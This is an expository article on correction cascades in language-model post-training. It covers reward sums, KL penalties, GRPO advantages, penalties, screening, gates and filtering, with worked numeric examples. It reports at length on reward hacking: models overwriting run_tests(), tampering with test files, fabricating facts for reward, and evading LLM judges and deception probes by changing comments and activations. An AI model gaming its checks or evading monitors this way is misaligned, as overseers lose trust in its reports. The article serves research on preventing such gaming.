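# Correction cascades in language-model post-training: layered rewards, penalties and filters

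## What correction cascades are and how training rewards are assembled

In a correction cascade, one part of a language model's training reward produces a behavior that the developers do not want, so they add another reward, a penalty or a filter to suppress it. The addition has side effects, which they then correct in turn. The term comes from software engineering. A group at Google used it for machine-learning models stacked on top of one another, in papers including a widely known one from 2015. In language models, the pattern occurs during post-training, which turns a network that only continues text into an assistant or an agent.

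The Chinese company DeepSeek documented a short chain of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a model that reasons at length before it answers. A forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained with two equally weighted rewards, an accuracy reward for correct final answers, which a program could verify, and a format reward for keeping its reasoning inside designated tags. During training, the model's first-attempt success rate on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Neither reward accounted for language, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning.

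DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward when training R1, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. To test the reward's effect, the researchers trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, while coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the slight drop in coding scores because people find the output more readable.

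DeepSeek also restricted the use of reward models in the last stage of R1's training. These are networks that score responses in place of a human judge, and DeepSeek used them for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. The stage ran for 1,700 steps, and the preference-based scores were added only in the final 400. With longer exposure, DeepSeek had seen the helpfulness score climb while results on Codeforces, a programming contest, fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a passage added after R1 appeared, gives a different reason for adding the scores late, which is that reasoning skills are fragile until the earlier stages have consolidated them. Both explanations may be right, but DeepSeek supports its own with a training curve.

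*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example from Amazon, with only two terms. The last of its eight successive training stages optimizes the score of an open reward model with a linear length penalty. Responses had grown longer during earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. The penalty lowers the score of an over-length response when the raw score is positive and leaves negative scores unchanged. During this stage, the model's win rate rose from 83.06% to 89.05% on a set of hard prompts and from 38.56% to 52.97% on creative writing, while the other monitored benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 points. The reward model and the penalty were used together, so the penalty's contribution cannot be determined from these gains.

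### The account from software engineering

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues set out to explain why machine-learning systems are easier to build than to maintain. They borrowed Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor of technical debt, which describes the long-term burden of developing software quickly. Correction cascades are one way this debt accumulates.

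Suppose a team has a working model for problem A, predicting which links people will click on a desktop computer, and now needs one for a slightly different problem, A′, predicting clicks on phones. Building a new model is slow, so the team may be tempted to train a small correction model that takes the first model's output as its input and learns only the difference. For a further problem A″, such as predicting clicks on phones in another country, the team can add another correction on top of the one for A′.

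Each layer works, at least when it is first added. But the correction for A′ now depends on the model for A, so anyone who wants to improve that model must work out how the change will affect everything built on it. Sculley and colleagues wrote that a cascade can end in an improvement deadlock, where making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse. They suggest how this can happen elsewhere in the paper. If an input signal is miscalibrated, a model that uses it has probably adjusted to the error, and an engineer who fixes the signal without warning will disrupt the model. They summed up the wider problem as the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything," and applied it to training settings and data selection as well as inputs. The passage on cascades is based on engineering experience, and it reports no experiment and no estimate of how often deadlocks occur.

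### What post-training does

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) illustrates the effect of post-training with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, gives the name and then continues with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, names the president, gives his dates in office and stops.

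Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to predict each response one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure assigns a number to each complete response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt.

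Where the number comes from matters a good deal for what follows. A rule-based reward comes from a program that compares an answer with the known solution, runs code against tests or checks the format. It covers only what a program can check. For everything else developers train a reward model on pairs of responses in which a person, or another model, has marked the better one. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, fits the scores so that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

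exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

This probability depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂. Adding ten to every score would leave the reward model's predicted preferences unchanged, so the zero point of its scale is arbitrary.

Post-training recipes have grown since the first chat assistants. Around the release of ChatGPT, the standard procedure had three steps and started from roughly 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, followed by about a million preference pairs and a short run with verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, by 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialists for different domains and then distilling them into one final model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Each specialist goes through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers can add corrections at many more points.

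### The weighted sum and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning needs a single number per response. When developers care about several things, the simplest way to get that number is to add up the component scores, each with a weight:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

In R1's final stage, the reward sum has terms for reasoning, general requests and language consistency. Such a sum is easy to extend by adding a term for each new concern, but it also lets a response earn credit on one term while failing on another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which an agent trained on such a sum earned more and more credit for how it behaved without getting more answers right. By step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell.

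One further term appears in most recipes. The model that enters reinforcement learning already writes well, and an optimizer left to chase the reward can destroy that. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood at the start of the stage. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over responses drawn from the current policy, of the logarithm of how much more probable a response is under the current policy than under the reference. Writing π for the current policy and π₀ for the reference, training tries to maximize

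average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible policy p assigns to each response y the probability

p(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and serves to make the probabilities add up to one. In words, a response's probability is its reference probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β, normalized. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result in a few lines and traces its history through statistical physics and control theory, where researchers had it well before the language-model literature rediscovered it. The argument is short enough to give here. Solve the formula for the reward, which yields r(y)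 = β log(p(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substitute this into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, and what remains is

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p).

The first part does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π = p is the only maximum. The proof requires Z to be finite, which it is whenever the reward has an upper bound.

Two properties of this solution matter for corrections. First, the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each reward component multiplies a response's probability by its own factor, exp(wₖrₖ/β). A new penalty therefore changes the odds between any two responses it scores differently, whatever the developers intended. *PoEM* (2026) uses the same objective, with a target reward that is a linear combination of other rewards, to predict what training on the combination would produce. Second,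 adding a constant to every response's reward has no effect, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Rewards therefore affect the probabilities only through their differences, measured in units of β.

As an invented example, suppose a question has two correct responses, one with reasoning entirely in the target language and one with only 80% of its words in that language, and the reference policy produces the mixed response four times as often. The accuracy reward is the same for both, so on its own it leaves the ratio at four to one. A language reward of weight 1 gives the single-language response 0.2 more than the mixed one. With β at 0.1, this shifts the odds by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, making the single-language response about 1.8 times as likely as the mixed one. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to exp(4), about 55, and makes the single-language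 response nearly 14 times as likely.

Real runs do not reach this optimum exactly, because they stop after a limited number of steps. *DeepSeek-R1* also departs from the textbook setting. Its algorithm rescales rewards within each group of sampled responses, and every 400 steps the trainers replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model. If each 400-step period reached its optimum, two periods would have the same effect as one with half the β. The formula is best read as a description of the direction and strength of the reward's effect on the policy.

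### A definition, and some cases that test it

Almost every training reward has several terms, and calling each one a correction would empty the word of meaning. A correction in the strict sense involves three things:

- a behavior that developers trace to a reward component already in use;
- a new reward, penalty, classifier or filter that they add to change the behavior, while the component itself stays as it was;
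- a dependence of the addition's right strength on that component, so that anyone who changes the component has to retune the addition.

A correction cascade is a series of such corrections in which later ones are tuned to the effects of earlier ones.

*BitsAI-Fix* (2025) describes a system that fixes issues flagged by automatic code checkers. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the model fixed 82.78% of issues, with a redundancy rate of 6.21%. The developers then gave 0.3 points for code that compiled and a full point for a complete fix. Accuracy rose to 84.02%, but redundancy also rose, to 7.62%. They then subtracted 0.1 points for every redundant edit, which cut redundancy to 1.72% and left accuracy at 84.68%. The right size for the penalty depends on the rewards around it. At 0.1 points each, three redundant edits cancel the credit for compiling, and if the developers halved that credit, two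 would more than cancel it. The new credit accounts for only 1.41 percentage points of the redundancy, since most of it was already there under the pass-or-fail reward. The penalty still worked, and it created no new problem on these measures.

R1's language reward easily passes the test of dependence. If a correct answer earns 1 and the language term has weight 1, a correct response with 70% of its words in the target language scores 1.7, and a wrong response entirely in that language scores 1.0. If the accuracy reward is cut to 0.2, the correct response scores only 0.9, so the wrong one now ranks higher even though the language term hasn't changed.

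It is harder to tell whether the accuracy reward caused the mixing. DeepSeek points to a base model trained on several languages, and by the formula above, a reward that does not depend on language should not change the proportion of mixed responses. Yet consistency got worse during training without the language term. Mixed reasoning may sometimes have helped the model reach correct answers, which would fit the slight loss on coding once DeepSeek discouraged it. Undirected drift over many updates could also have reduced consistency, and comparing two runs cannot separate these explanations.

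Rufus-Air's length penalty depends on where its reward model's scale places zero. The penalty applies only to responses with a positive raw score, but the zero point of a Bradley–Terry scale is arbitrary. The prompts for this stage came from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and the reward model gave that dataset's own preferred responses an average score of −4.23. If a different reward model ranked every response identically but scored each five points higher, the penalty would apply to some responses that it now exempts. Without the penalty, switching to that model would change nothing, because a constant added to every score cancels out in training. Rufus-Air is a less clear example of a correction cascade when it comes to cause, since the growth in length that prompted the penalty came from earlier stages that used other rewards.

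None of these examples is yet a deep cascade. Another stage of Rufus-Air, which trains the model to search the web, comes close. An early version of its reward included a bonus for presenting an answer in the required format, and the policy learned to earn it by guessing without searching. Chang and colleagues removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls before any positive reward. The requirement doesn't check whether the answer uses the search results, so the policy can still succeed by answering from memory and running a couple of unnecessary searches. A penalty on such searches would be the next layer, but the team left the reward unchanged and chose to audit transcripts for the problem.

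Multiple rewards can look like corrections when they actually serve independent goals. In R1's last stage, each general prompt came from either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset and was scored by the matching reward model. DeepSeek did not add the safety model to undo something the helpfulness model had caused, and a new helpfulness model would not by itself require a new safety scale. Such goals can still interfere with each other inside the network. Rufus-Air scored 73.5 on a test of graduate-level science before the stage that trained coding and 67.9 after it, although two measurements of a later checkpoint differ by more than two points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Interference of this kind comes from training one model for many purposes, and it becomes part of a cascade only if someone adds a reward to offset it.

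A repair to the original grader also falls outside the definition. In the stage that teaches Rufus-Air to follow instructions, the team scores each response against a list of conditions. When the list included optional conditions as well as required ones, about ten per task, the policy began to write long, redundant responses to cover as many as possible. The final recipe scores only the required conditions, and under that rule responses grew shorter over training. This stage has no length penalty, so there is no weight to retune if the conditions change. In the last stage of the same recipe, where a similar problem appeared, the team left the reward model unchanged and added a penalty. DeepSeek made sure that the preferred and rejected responses in its helpfulness data had comparable lengths, which addresses a reward model's bias toward length before the model is trained.

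### From stacked models to a single set of weights

In the 2015 account, the models remain separate while the system runs. The model for A produces an output, and the correction model for A′ takes that output as input and produces another. The dependency causes problems, but an engineer can see where it is, log both outputs, compare them and switch the correction off.

In post-training, corrections stay separate only during training. Each reward component is a separate piece of code, and a developer can see its score for any response. But the scores are used only to adjust the policy, which is the model the developer releases. A length penalty, for example, makes many small changes to parameters that also encode everything else the model can do, so the trained model has no separate module for shortening answers. Deleting the penalty from the training code does not change a model already trained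 with it. Classifiers and filters that run alongside the finished model do stay separate, like the older kind of correction.

Chang and colleagues note that their order of stages cannot protect earlier gains, since "every later stage updates the same parameters." Training the model as a coding agent raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, from 65.6% to 67.8%, but after two more stages the score was back at 65.6%. The team had not run the test between those two stages, so it could not tell whether the web-search training or the final stage, which used a reward model and a length penalty, had caused the drop.

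## The forms a correction takes and its effect on a training update

Developers can correct a behavior at several points between collecting the training data and showing a response to a user. They can add a penalty or a bonus to the weighted sum of rewards. They can also count some terms only when a response meets a requirement, which acts as a gate. Screening drops flagged responses from the training update, and filtering removes bad examples from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning begins. After training, developers can add an instruction to the model's prompt or run a classifier that blocks some outputs. The policy learns something different from each correction, and the differences are easiest to see in a single update.

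### One update with four responses

Many recent recipes, including the one for DeepSeek-R1, use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses. The algorithm scores each response and subtracts the group's mean score to get that response's advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so the algorithm does not separate the part of the response that produced the score from the rest.

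Suppose a programming prompt produces four responses. One solves the problem, one passes the tests only by exploiting a flaw in them, and two fail. The reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, so the mean reward is 0.5. The table shows the advantages before any correction and after each of four possible corrections, using a penalty of 1.

| Response | No correction | Exploit penalized | Exploit screened out | Honest success penalized by mistake | Honest success screened out by mistake |
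|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.67 | −0.25 | none |
| Exploit | +0.50 | −0.25 | none | +0.75 | +0.67 |
| Failure | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| Failure | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

Without a correction, the update promotes the exploit as strongly as the honest solution. The penalty lowers the exploit's reward to 0 and the group mean to 0.25, so the update makes the exploit less likely and promotes the honest solution more strongly. Screening removes the exploit, and the mean of the three remaining responses is one third. The honest solution is promoted almost as strongly as under the penalty, but the update does not push against the exploit.

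The last two columns show the case where the classifier flags the honest success and misses the exploit. Under either correction, the exploit is now reinforced more than anything else in the group. The penalty also makes the honest solution less likely, while screening only leaves it unused. If the classifier flags both, the remaining rewards are all equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

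A penalty of 1 only lowers the exploit's reward to that of a failure. In a group with one exploit and three failures, every reward would then be 0, and the update would not discourage the exploit. A penalty of 2 would give the exploit an advantage of −0.75, but each failure would get +0.25, so the update would also make those failures more likely. Adding a bonus of 1 to every unflagged response has the same effect as subtracting 1 from every flagged one, because only differences within the group matter.

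The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much the size of a penalty matters. If a group contains three honest solutions and one exploit with a penalty of 0.25, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, and the exploit's advantage after the division is −1.73. A penalty of 1 would give the same advantage. But if the other three responses are failures, the exploit's reward of 0.75 is the highest in the group, and its advantage is +1.73, just as it would be with no penalty. A small penalty can therefore be enough to discourage an exploit when the policy often solves the problem honestly, but it can be useless when honest solutions are rare.

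*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 on a 7-billion-parameter model playing an arithmetic game. The model could win either by solving the problem or by tampering with the files that defined the problem and its test. All three penalties brought cheating below 20% while honest performance continued to improve, and larger penalties worked better. This fits the arithmetic of the training update, since the model could solve many of the problems. The effect also carried over to ordinary programming problems. As the penalty increased, the share of apparently successful solutions that gamed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

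### Penalties and screening on LeetCode problems

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares penalties and screening in full training runs. It extends the same team's 2025 benchmark. The 2025 runs lasted 200 steps, with three seeds (repeats with different random choices) for each setup. The 2026 runs lasted 400 steps and used ten seeds. Both sets of runs trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A solution that passed all the tests earned 3 points, and valid code earned another 0.5.

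The loophole was that the model could replace run_tests(), the function that evaluated its solution, by defining its own function with that name in its response. Each prompt mentioned run_tests() and its purpose, but not that it could be replaced. Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in only 0.09% of its responses, which is about one attempt every four steps at 256 responses per step.

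In the 2025 runs, every uncorrected model began to exploit the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. At the end, the models exploited it in about 79% of test responses, and in another 14% they solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests. Some wrote an evaluation function that returned immediately. Others printed the results without checking them, or wrote tests that matched their own wrong answers. The models still did this when the researchers changed the function's name for the final evaluation, so they had not merely memorized the name.

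The researchers had the real tests, so they could label every exploit correctly. With these labels, a penalty of 3 points kept exploitation at about 0%, and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either correction solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers, and they could not fully explain it.

Screening performed worse in the longer runs. Wong and colleagues found that exploitation took over in four of ten runs, even though perfect labels removed every exploit from the update. They trace this to the definition of an exploit, which required both an overwritten test and a wrong solution. A correct solution that also overwrote the tests passed the screen and received a positive advantage. Since the advantage applies to every token, training reinforced the overwriting along with the solution. Once the policy habitually overwrote the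 tests, it could pass them without a correct solution. A penalty based on the same labels also misses overwriting when the solution is correct, but it does discourage overwriting when the solution is wrong.

The researchers also made the labels less accurate by flipping 10% or 30% of them at random. In the 2025 runs, one of the three models trained with a penalty and 90% accurate labels learned the exploit, which brought the average for that setup to 15%. The rewards show how this can happen. An exploit that the classifier catches keeps only the 0.5 points for valid code, while one that it misses earns 3.5, so the average is

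0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

This is better than the 0.5 points an unflagged wrong answer earns. Raising the penalty to 4 points would lower the average to −0.1, but it would also take more points from honest solutions that the classifier flagged by mistake.

Whether the exploit earns more reward than an honest attempt also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. With the 3-point penalty and 90% accuracy, a correct solution earns 3.2 on average and a wrong one 0.2. If the policy solves a share s of the problems, an honest attempt therefore earns 0.2 + 3s on average. At the 35% solve rate that Wong and colleagues observed when exploitation broke out, this is 1.25, well above the exploit's 0.8. At 20%, about where the model started, the two are equal. Easier problems should therefore make exploitation less common, and they did. Without any classifier, all the runs on the standard problems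 learned the exploit, compared with 60% on a set where the model started at a 49% solve rate.

The same calculation predicts much more exploitation when labels are 70% accurate. The exploit would earn an average reward of 1.4, and the policy would have to solve 60% of the problems honestly to match it. Yet in the 2025 runs, none of the three models trained with a penalty at this accuracy went above 20% exploitation. Three runs are too few to tell whether this was luck. With ten seeds, less accurate labels did lead to more exploitation.

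Penalties generally suppressed the exploit better than screening in the 2025 runs. Across all the classifiers, exploitation rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening reduced coding performance less than penalties did, by an average of 2.3 percentage points at equal classifier accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). The difference is noticeable for a model that solved about 12% of the test problems before training. Under both methods, coding performance was worse when the classifier was less accurate.

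### Classifier error under training

Randomly flipped labels have no pattern for the policy to learn. But real classifiers make systematic errors, and reinforcement learning favors responses that gain reward from those errors.

The 2025 benchmark included two real classifiers. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model in training. The team trained it on examples of the exploit from held-out problems. The probe was only 80% accurate during the three penalty runs, but all of them ended with no exploitation, a better result than with randomly degraded labels that were 90% accurate. When the team used the probe for screening instead, one of three models learned the exploit.

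The other classifier was a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. It identified exploits with 67% accuracy on held-out responses before training but only about 50% during training. It still caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits, so many of its errors were false alarms. Using the judge as a penalty gave some protection, but two of three models learned the exploit when it was used as a screen. With both methods, coding performance fell well below that of models trained with the probe or perfect labels.

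The errors can build up, as they did in one of the failed screening runs. The policy's responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was wrong more often than right. The judge began to flag almost everything, which left few responses in each update. Correct solutions were already rare, so any exploits that passed the screen were compared mostly with failures and strongly reinforced. By the end, nearly all the unscreened responses were exploits.

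In 2026, Wong and colleagues tested classifiers built with less information about the loophole. They trained one probe on general examples of deception and gave a larger judge, Qwen3-235B, only a generic description of reward hacking. With either one as a penalty, the policy learned the exploit in most runs. Random errors were less harmful. Labels with random errors, at 70% or 90% accuracy, did at least as well as real classifiers that were equally or more accurate before training. A developer who tests a classifier only on a fixed set of examples would miss this difference. The Qwen judge scored 86% on such a set, but its accuracy fell by 43% over the first three training runs. The accuracy of three other judges, which the policy had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses.

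To find out how responses got past the judge, the researchers compared exploits from runs with and without it. Explanations after the code appeared in 29% of exploits with the judge and 5% without it, and the judge missed these exploits slightly more often, though the correlation was only −0.03. A clearer change was that comments describing the code as broken or unfinished fell from 42% of exploits without the judge to 6% with it. The judge caught exploits with such comments more often. Responses that began directly with code became less common even though they were harder for the judge to catch, so not every change helped the policy evade detection.

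The policy evaded the deception probe in two stages. It first moved toward exploits that the probe had scored too low from the start. Later, its activations also changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have from the original model's activations. Screening prevented the second change but not the first. A screened response contributes no advantage to the training update, so the policy gets less information about what the probe detects.

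A stronger penalty, which rose with the probe's score to a maximum of twice the correctness reward, made 40% of runs collapse into useless answers, such as a function that returned its input unchanged. When the classifier flags most of a group, a harmless non-answer can have the highest reward and so the largest advantage. Penalties at half the correctness reward were too weak to reduce exploitation.

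### Weighted sums and gates

A correction can also fail when all its measurements are accurate, because a plain sum adds each one to the reward separately. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the search agent whose reward rose as its accuracy fell. Its reward had five terms. The main term, F1, measured how closely an answer's words matched the reference answer. The agent also earned credit for grounding, meaning that its answer used words from the retrieved text, and it lost points for making many tool calls, repeating searches or writing malformed calls.

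Around step 500, the agent answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly. By step 1,000 this had dropped to 19.9%, although its training score had climbed to about 0.50 and its grounding score was about 88%. The run later collapsed into overlong, truncated responses. Verma doubled the maximum length, but the collapse came back, and he concluded that the reward structure was at fault.

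Group-relative training worsens this weakness on hard questions. Suppose all four responses to a question are wrong, but two earn 0.3 for grounding. F1 is zero for all four, so grounding alone determines the update, and those two responses get advantages of +0.15. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, their advantages become +1, the same as two correct answers would get in a group with two wrong ones. The agent can therefore learn a lot about looking well grounded from questions it never answers correctly.

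Verma's solution was to make the side terms depend on the answer:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding − penalties),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. In the group of four wrong answers, every reward is now zero and grounding has no effect. A simple on-off gate would also do this, but the smooth version gives partly correct answers some credit for good behavior.

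Verma warns that if almost every answer has an F1 of zero, the gate stays closed and the agent learns nothing from the side terms. The formula also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that fails after forty searches scores the same as one that fails after a single search. If the penalties on a perfect answer exceed any grounding credit by more than 1.37, the answer scores below zero, lower than a completely wrong answer. The gate's condition can also be a poor proxy for what developers want, as with Rufus-Air's requirement of two successful tool calls.

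Verma's evidence for the gate comes from a few comparison runs. A run without the gate did not collapse but did worse, and one that replaced the gate with a constant did worst. Training on F1 alone collapsed, with excessive searching, so the side terms were useful. The tests that removed one side term at a time were incomplete. Two evaluations of the final agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma had not resolved the difference.

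Wong and colleagues' biography task also shows the problem with summing rewards. The model wrote short biographies and earned points for the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported, for the number of claims up to 15, and for quality. When the researchers doubled the weight on the number of claims, the model learned to invent facts. Its score for number of claims reached 0.96 out of 1, but its correctness score fell from 0.23 before training to 0.11. Models trained with equal weights did not do this. Yet even with equal weights, the biographies with invented facts would score 1.46 in total, compared with 1.40 for those models.

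Multiplying the detail and correctness scores would remove this advantage. For a biography with up to 15 claims, the product is the number of supported claims divided by 15, so a false claim adds nothing to the score.

The same task contains a correction that works in only one direction. Earlier models had learned to write extremely simple sentences, so the researchers penalized text below a grade 15 reading level. Text above that level receives no penalty, even though models that learned to invent facts often wrote at grade 25 to 30 or higher.

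### Filtering the fine-tuning data

In filtering, developers remove examples of the unwanted behavior from the data the model learns to imitate, before any rewards are given. This makes the behavior less likely in the policy that enters reinforcement learning. GRPO can reinforce only responses that the policy produces, so a behavior that almost never appears has little chance to become more common.

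Khalifa and colleagues tested this with their arithmetic game. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to generate about 16,000 example solutions and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the game's test. About 1.2% of these, roughly 190 examples, had passed by cheating, and the filter could not remove them because it relied on the same test.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat when it went straight into reinforcement learning. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on the 15,599 examples, it ended up cheating in more than 96% of its responses after reinforcement learning. When they removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any correction they tried. The comparison covers only this model, which they chose because it was the most susceptible. Llama 3.1 8B barely cheated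 even after training on the unfiltered examples.

Clean data does not rule out the behavior. Two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning found the exploit without any examples, as Qwen3-4B did on LeetCode. Filtering also needs a reliable way to recognize bad examples, but developers have to filter a fixed dataset only once, whereas a penalty needs a check on every response during training. In the arithmetic game, a simple comparison could find every exploit because each one changed a file, but few exploits in real training leave such a clear trace.

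### Prompts and classifiers at deployment

An instruction added to the prompt after training can affect the model's behavior but does not change its weights, so the effect lasts only as long as the instruction stays in the prompt. Verma tried several descriptions of the search tool without retraining his agent, and the best one raised average accuracy by about one percentage point.

An instruction added to the prompt during training affects the update because the policy learns from responses to the altered prompt. Khalifa and colleagues tried two wordings of an instruction not to modify the tests. Cheating fell faster than with penalties, but honest performance dropped to zero under the stricter wording and settled near 40% under the milder one.

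They also tried inoculation prompting, which means instructing the model to use the exploit during training and removing the instruction afterward. The model is meant to associate the exploit with the instruction. Cheating nearly disappeared once the instruction was removed, although honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered. The method was less reliable in the 2025 LeetCode runs. Some models rarely exploited the loophole afterward, while others had learned the exploit almost completely, and the prompt that gave the best protection also reduced coding performance the most.

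An output classifier blocks some of a policy's responses without changing the policy. Before training, the Qwen judge caught 67% of exploits and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other responses. If developers used it at those rates to filter the uncorrected LeetCode model, which exploits the tests in 79% of responses, about 460 of every 1,000 responses would get through, and 56% of those would be exploits. For a model that exploits the tests in only 1% of responses, exploits would make up about 0.3% of the responses that get through.

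A deployed classifier has one advantage over the same classifier used in training: the policy does not learn from its decisions. Its error rate can still change as users bring new requests, but no training process is pushing the policy toward responses it misjudges. This changes if developers fine-tune the next model on the responses that got through. The classifier then serves as a data filter, and the next model is trained to imitate any exploits the classifier missed.

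## How a correction comes to depend on the component it corrects

A correction that works can make the component it corrects harder to improve. Once developers tune a penalty to cancel an error in a reward model, the penalty is right only while the error remains. A hypothetical example with a single feature shows how this leads to a deadlock.

### A deadlock in numbers

Suppose the feature is a closing summary, and half of the reference policy's responses have one. On ordinary questions the summary has no value to readers, but a flawed reward model adds 2 points for it. Assume that β is 1, that responses with and without a summary are otherwise equally good, and that training reaches the KL-regularized optimum. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from this optimum.

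The odds of a summary start at one to one. The error adds 2 points to every response with a summary, which multiplies the odds by exp(2), about 7.4, so the trained policy writes a summary in 88% of its responses. The developers then subtract 2 points from every response with a summary. This penalty cancels the error, and the frequency returns to 50%.

Later, the team trains a better reward model that gives no extra reward for summaries. If they install it but keep the penalty, the share of responses with a summary falls to 12%. If they remove the penalty but keep the old reward model, the share rises back to 88%. It stays at 50% only if they make both changes at once.

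Making a worthless feature rare is harmful because the policy incurs a KL penalty for the change and gains nothing. Measured by the true value of its responses minus the KL penalty, the policy at 12% is 0.33 points below the best possible, and so is the policy at 88%. The accurate reward model with a leftover penalty is therefore as bad as the flawed one with no penalty.

If the penalty stays at 2, the trained policy gets worse as the new reward model gets more accurate, so a partial repair does less damage than a complete one. A reward model that adds 1.5 points for a summary gives a summary frequency of 38%, and one that adds 1 point gives 27%.

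The developers then find that summaries are useful in tutorials, where they are worth 1 point, so they add a third layer, a bonus of 1 for summaries on tutorial prompts. Because the flawed reward model and the penalty cancel each other, the bonus raises the frequency of summaries on tutorials to 73%, the same as a fully accurate reward would. The developers later train a repaired reward model that gives summaries the correct 1 point on tutorials and nothing elsewhere. The table shows every combination.

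| Reward model | Penalty of 2 | Tutorial bonus of 1 | Summaries on ordinary prompts | Summaries on tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | kept | kept | 50% | 73% |
| Flawed | removed | kept | 88% | 95% |
| Flawed | kept | removed | 50% | 50% |
| Flawed | removed | removed | 88% | 88% |
| Repaired | kept | kept | 12% | 50% |
| Repaired | removed | kept | 50% | 88% |
| Repaired | kept | removed | 12% | 27% |
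| Repaired | removed | removed | 50% | 73% |

Only the first and last rows have the right frequencies on both kinds of prompt, and getting from one to the other takes three changes.

A careful team would normally test one change at a time against its current recipe, the first row. When it tries the repaired reward model, summaries drop to 12% on ordinary prompts and 50% on tutorials. Removing the penalty greatly increases summaries on both kinds of prompt, and removing the bonus makes tutorials worse. The team runs each test correctly, and each result favors the current recipe. It rejects the repaired reward model even if that model agrees with human preferences more often, because the test measures the model together with two corrections for errors it no longer makes. Testing two changes at a time would not help, and testing every combination of ten components that can be switched on or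 off would take 1,024 training runs.

The team might also try to keep the new reward model usable by adding a bonus of 2 for summaries on all prompts. This restores 50% on ordinary prompts but raises tutorials to 88%, so the tutorials need another correction. The cascade now has four layers, even though the reward model no longer has any errors.

This is the improvement deadlock that Sculley and colleagues described in general terms. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) later precisely defined a related problem, the self-defeating improvement, in which a model gets better on its own test but another model that depends on it gets worse, even after retraining. The example with summaries has this form, since every row of the table describes a freshly trained policy. Retraining the policy does not help while the reward still includes an outdated penalty.

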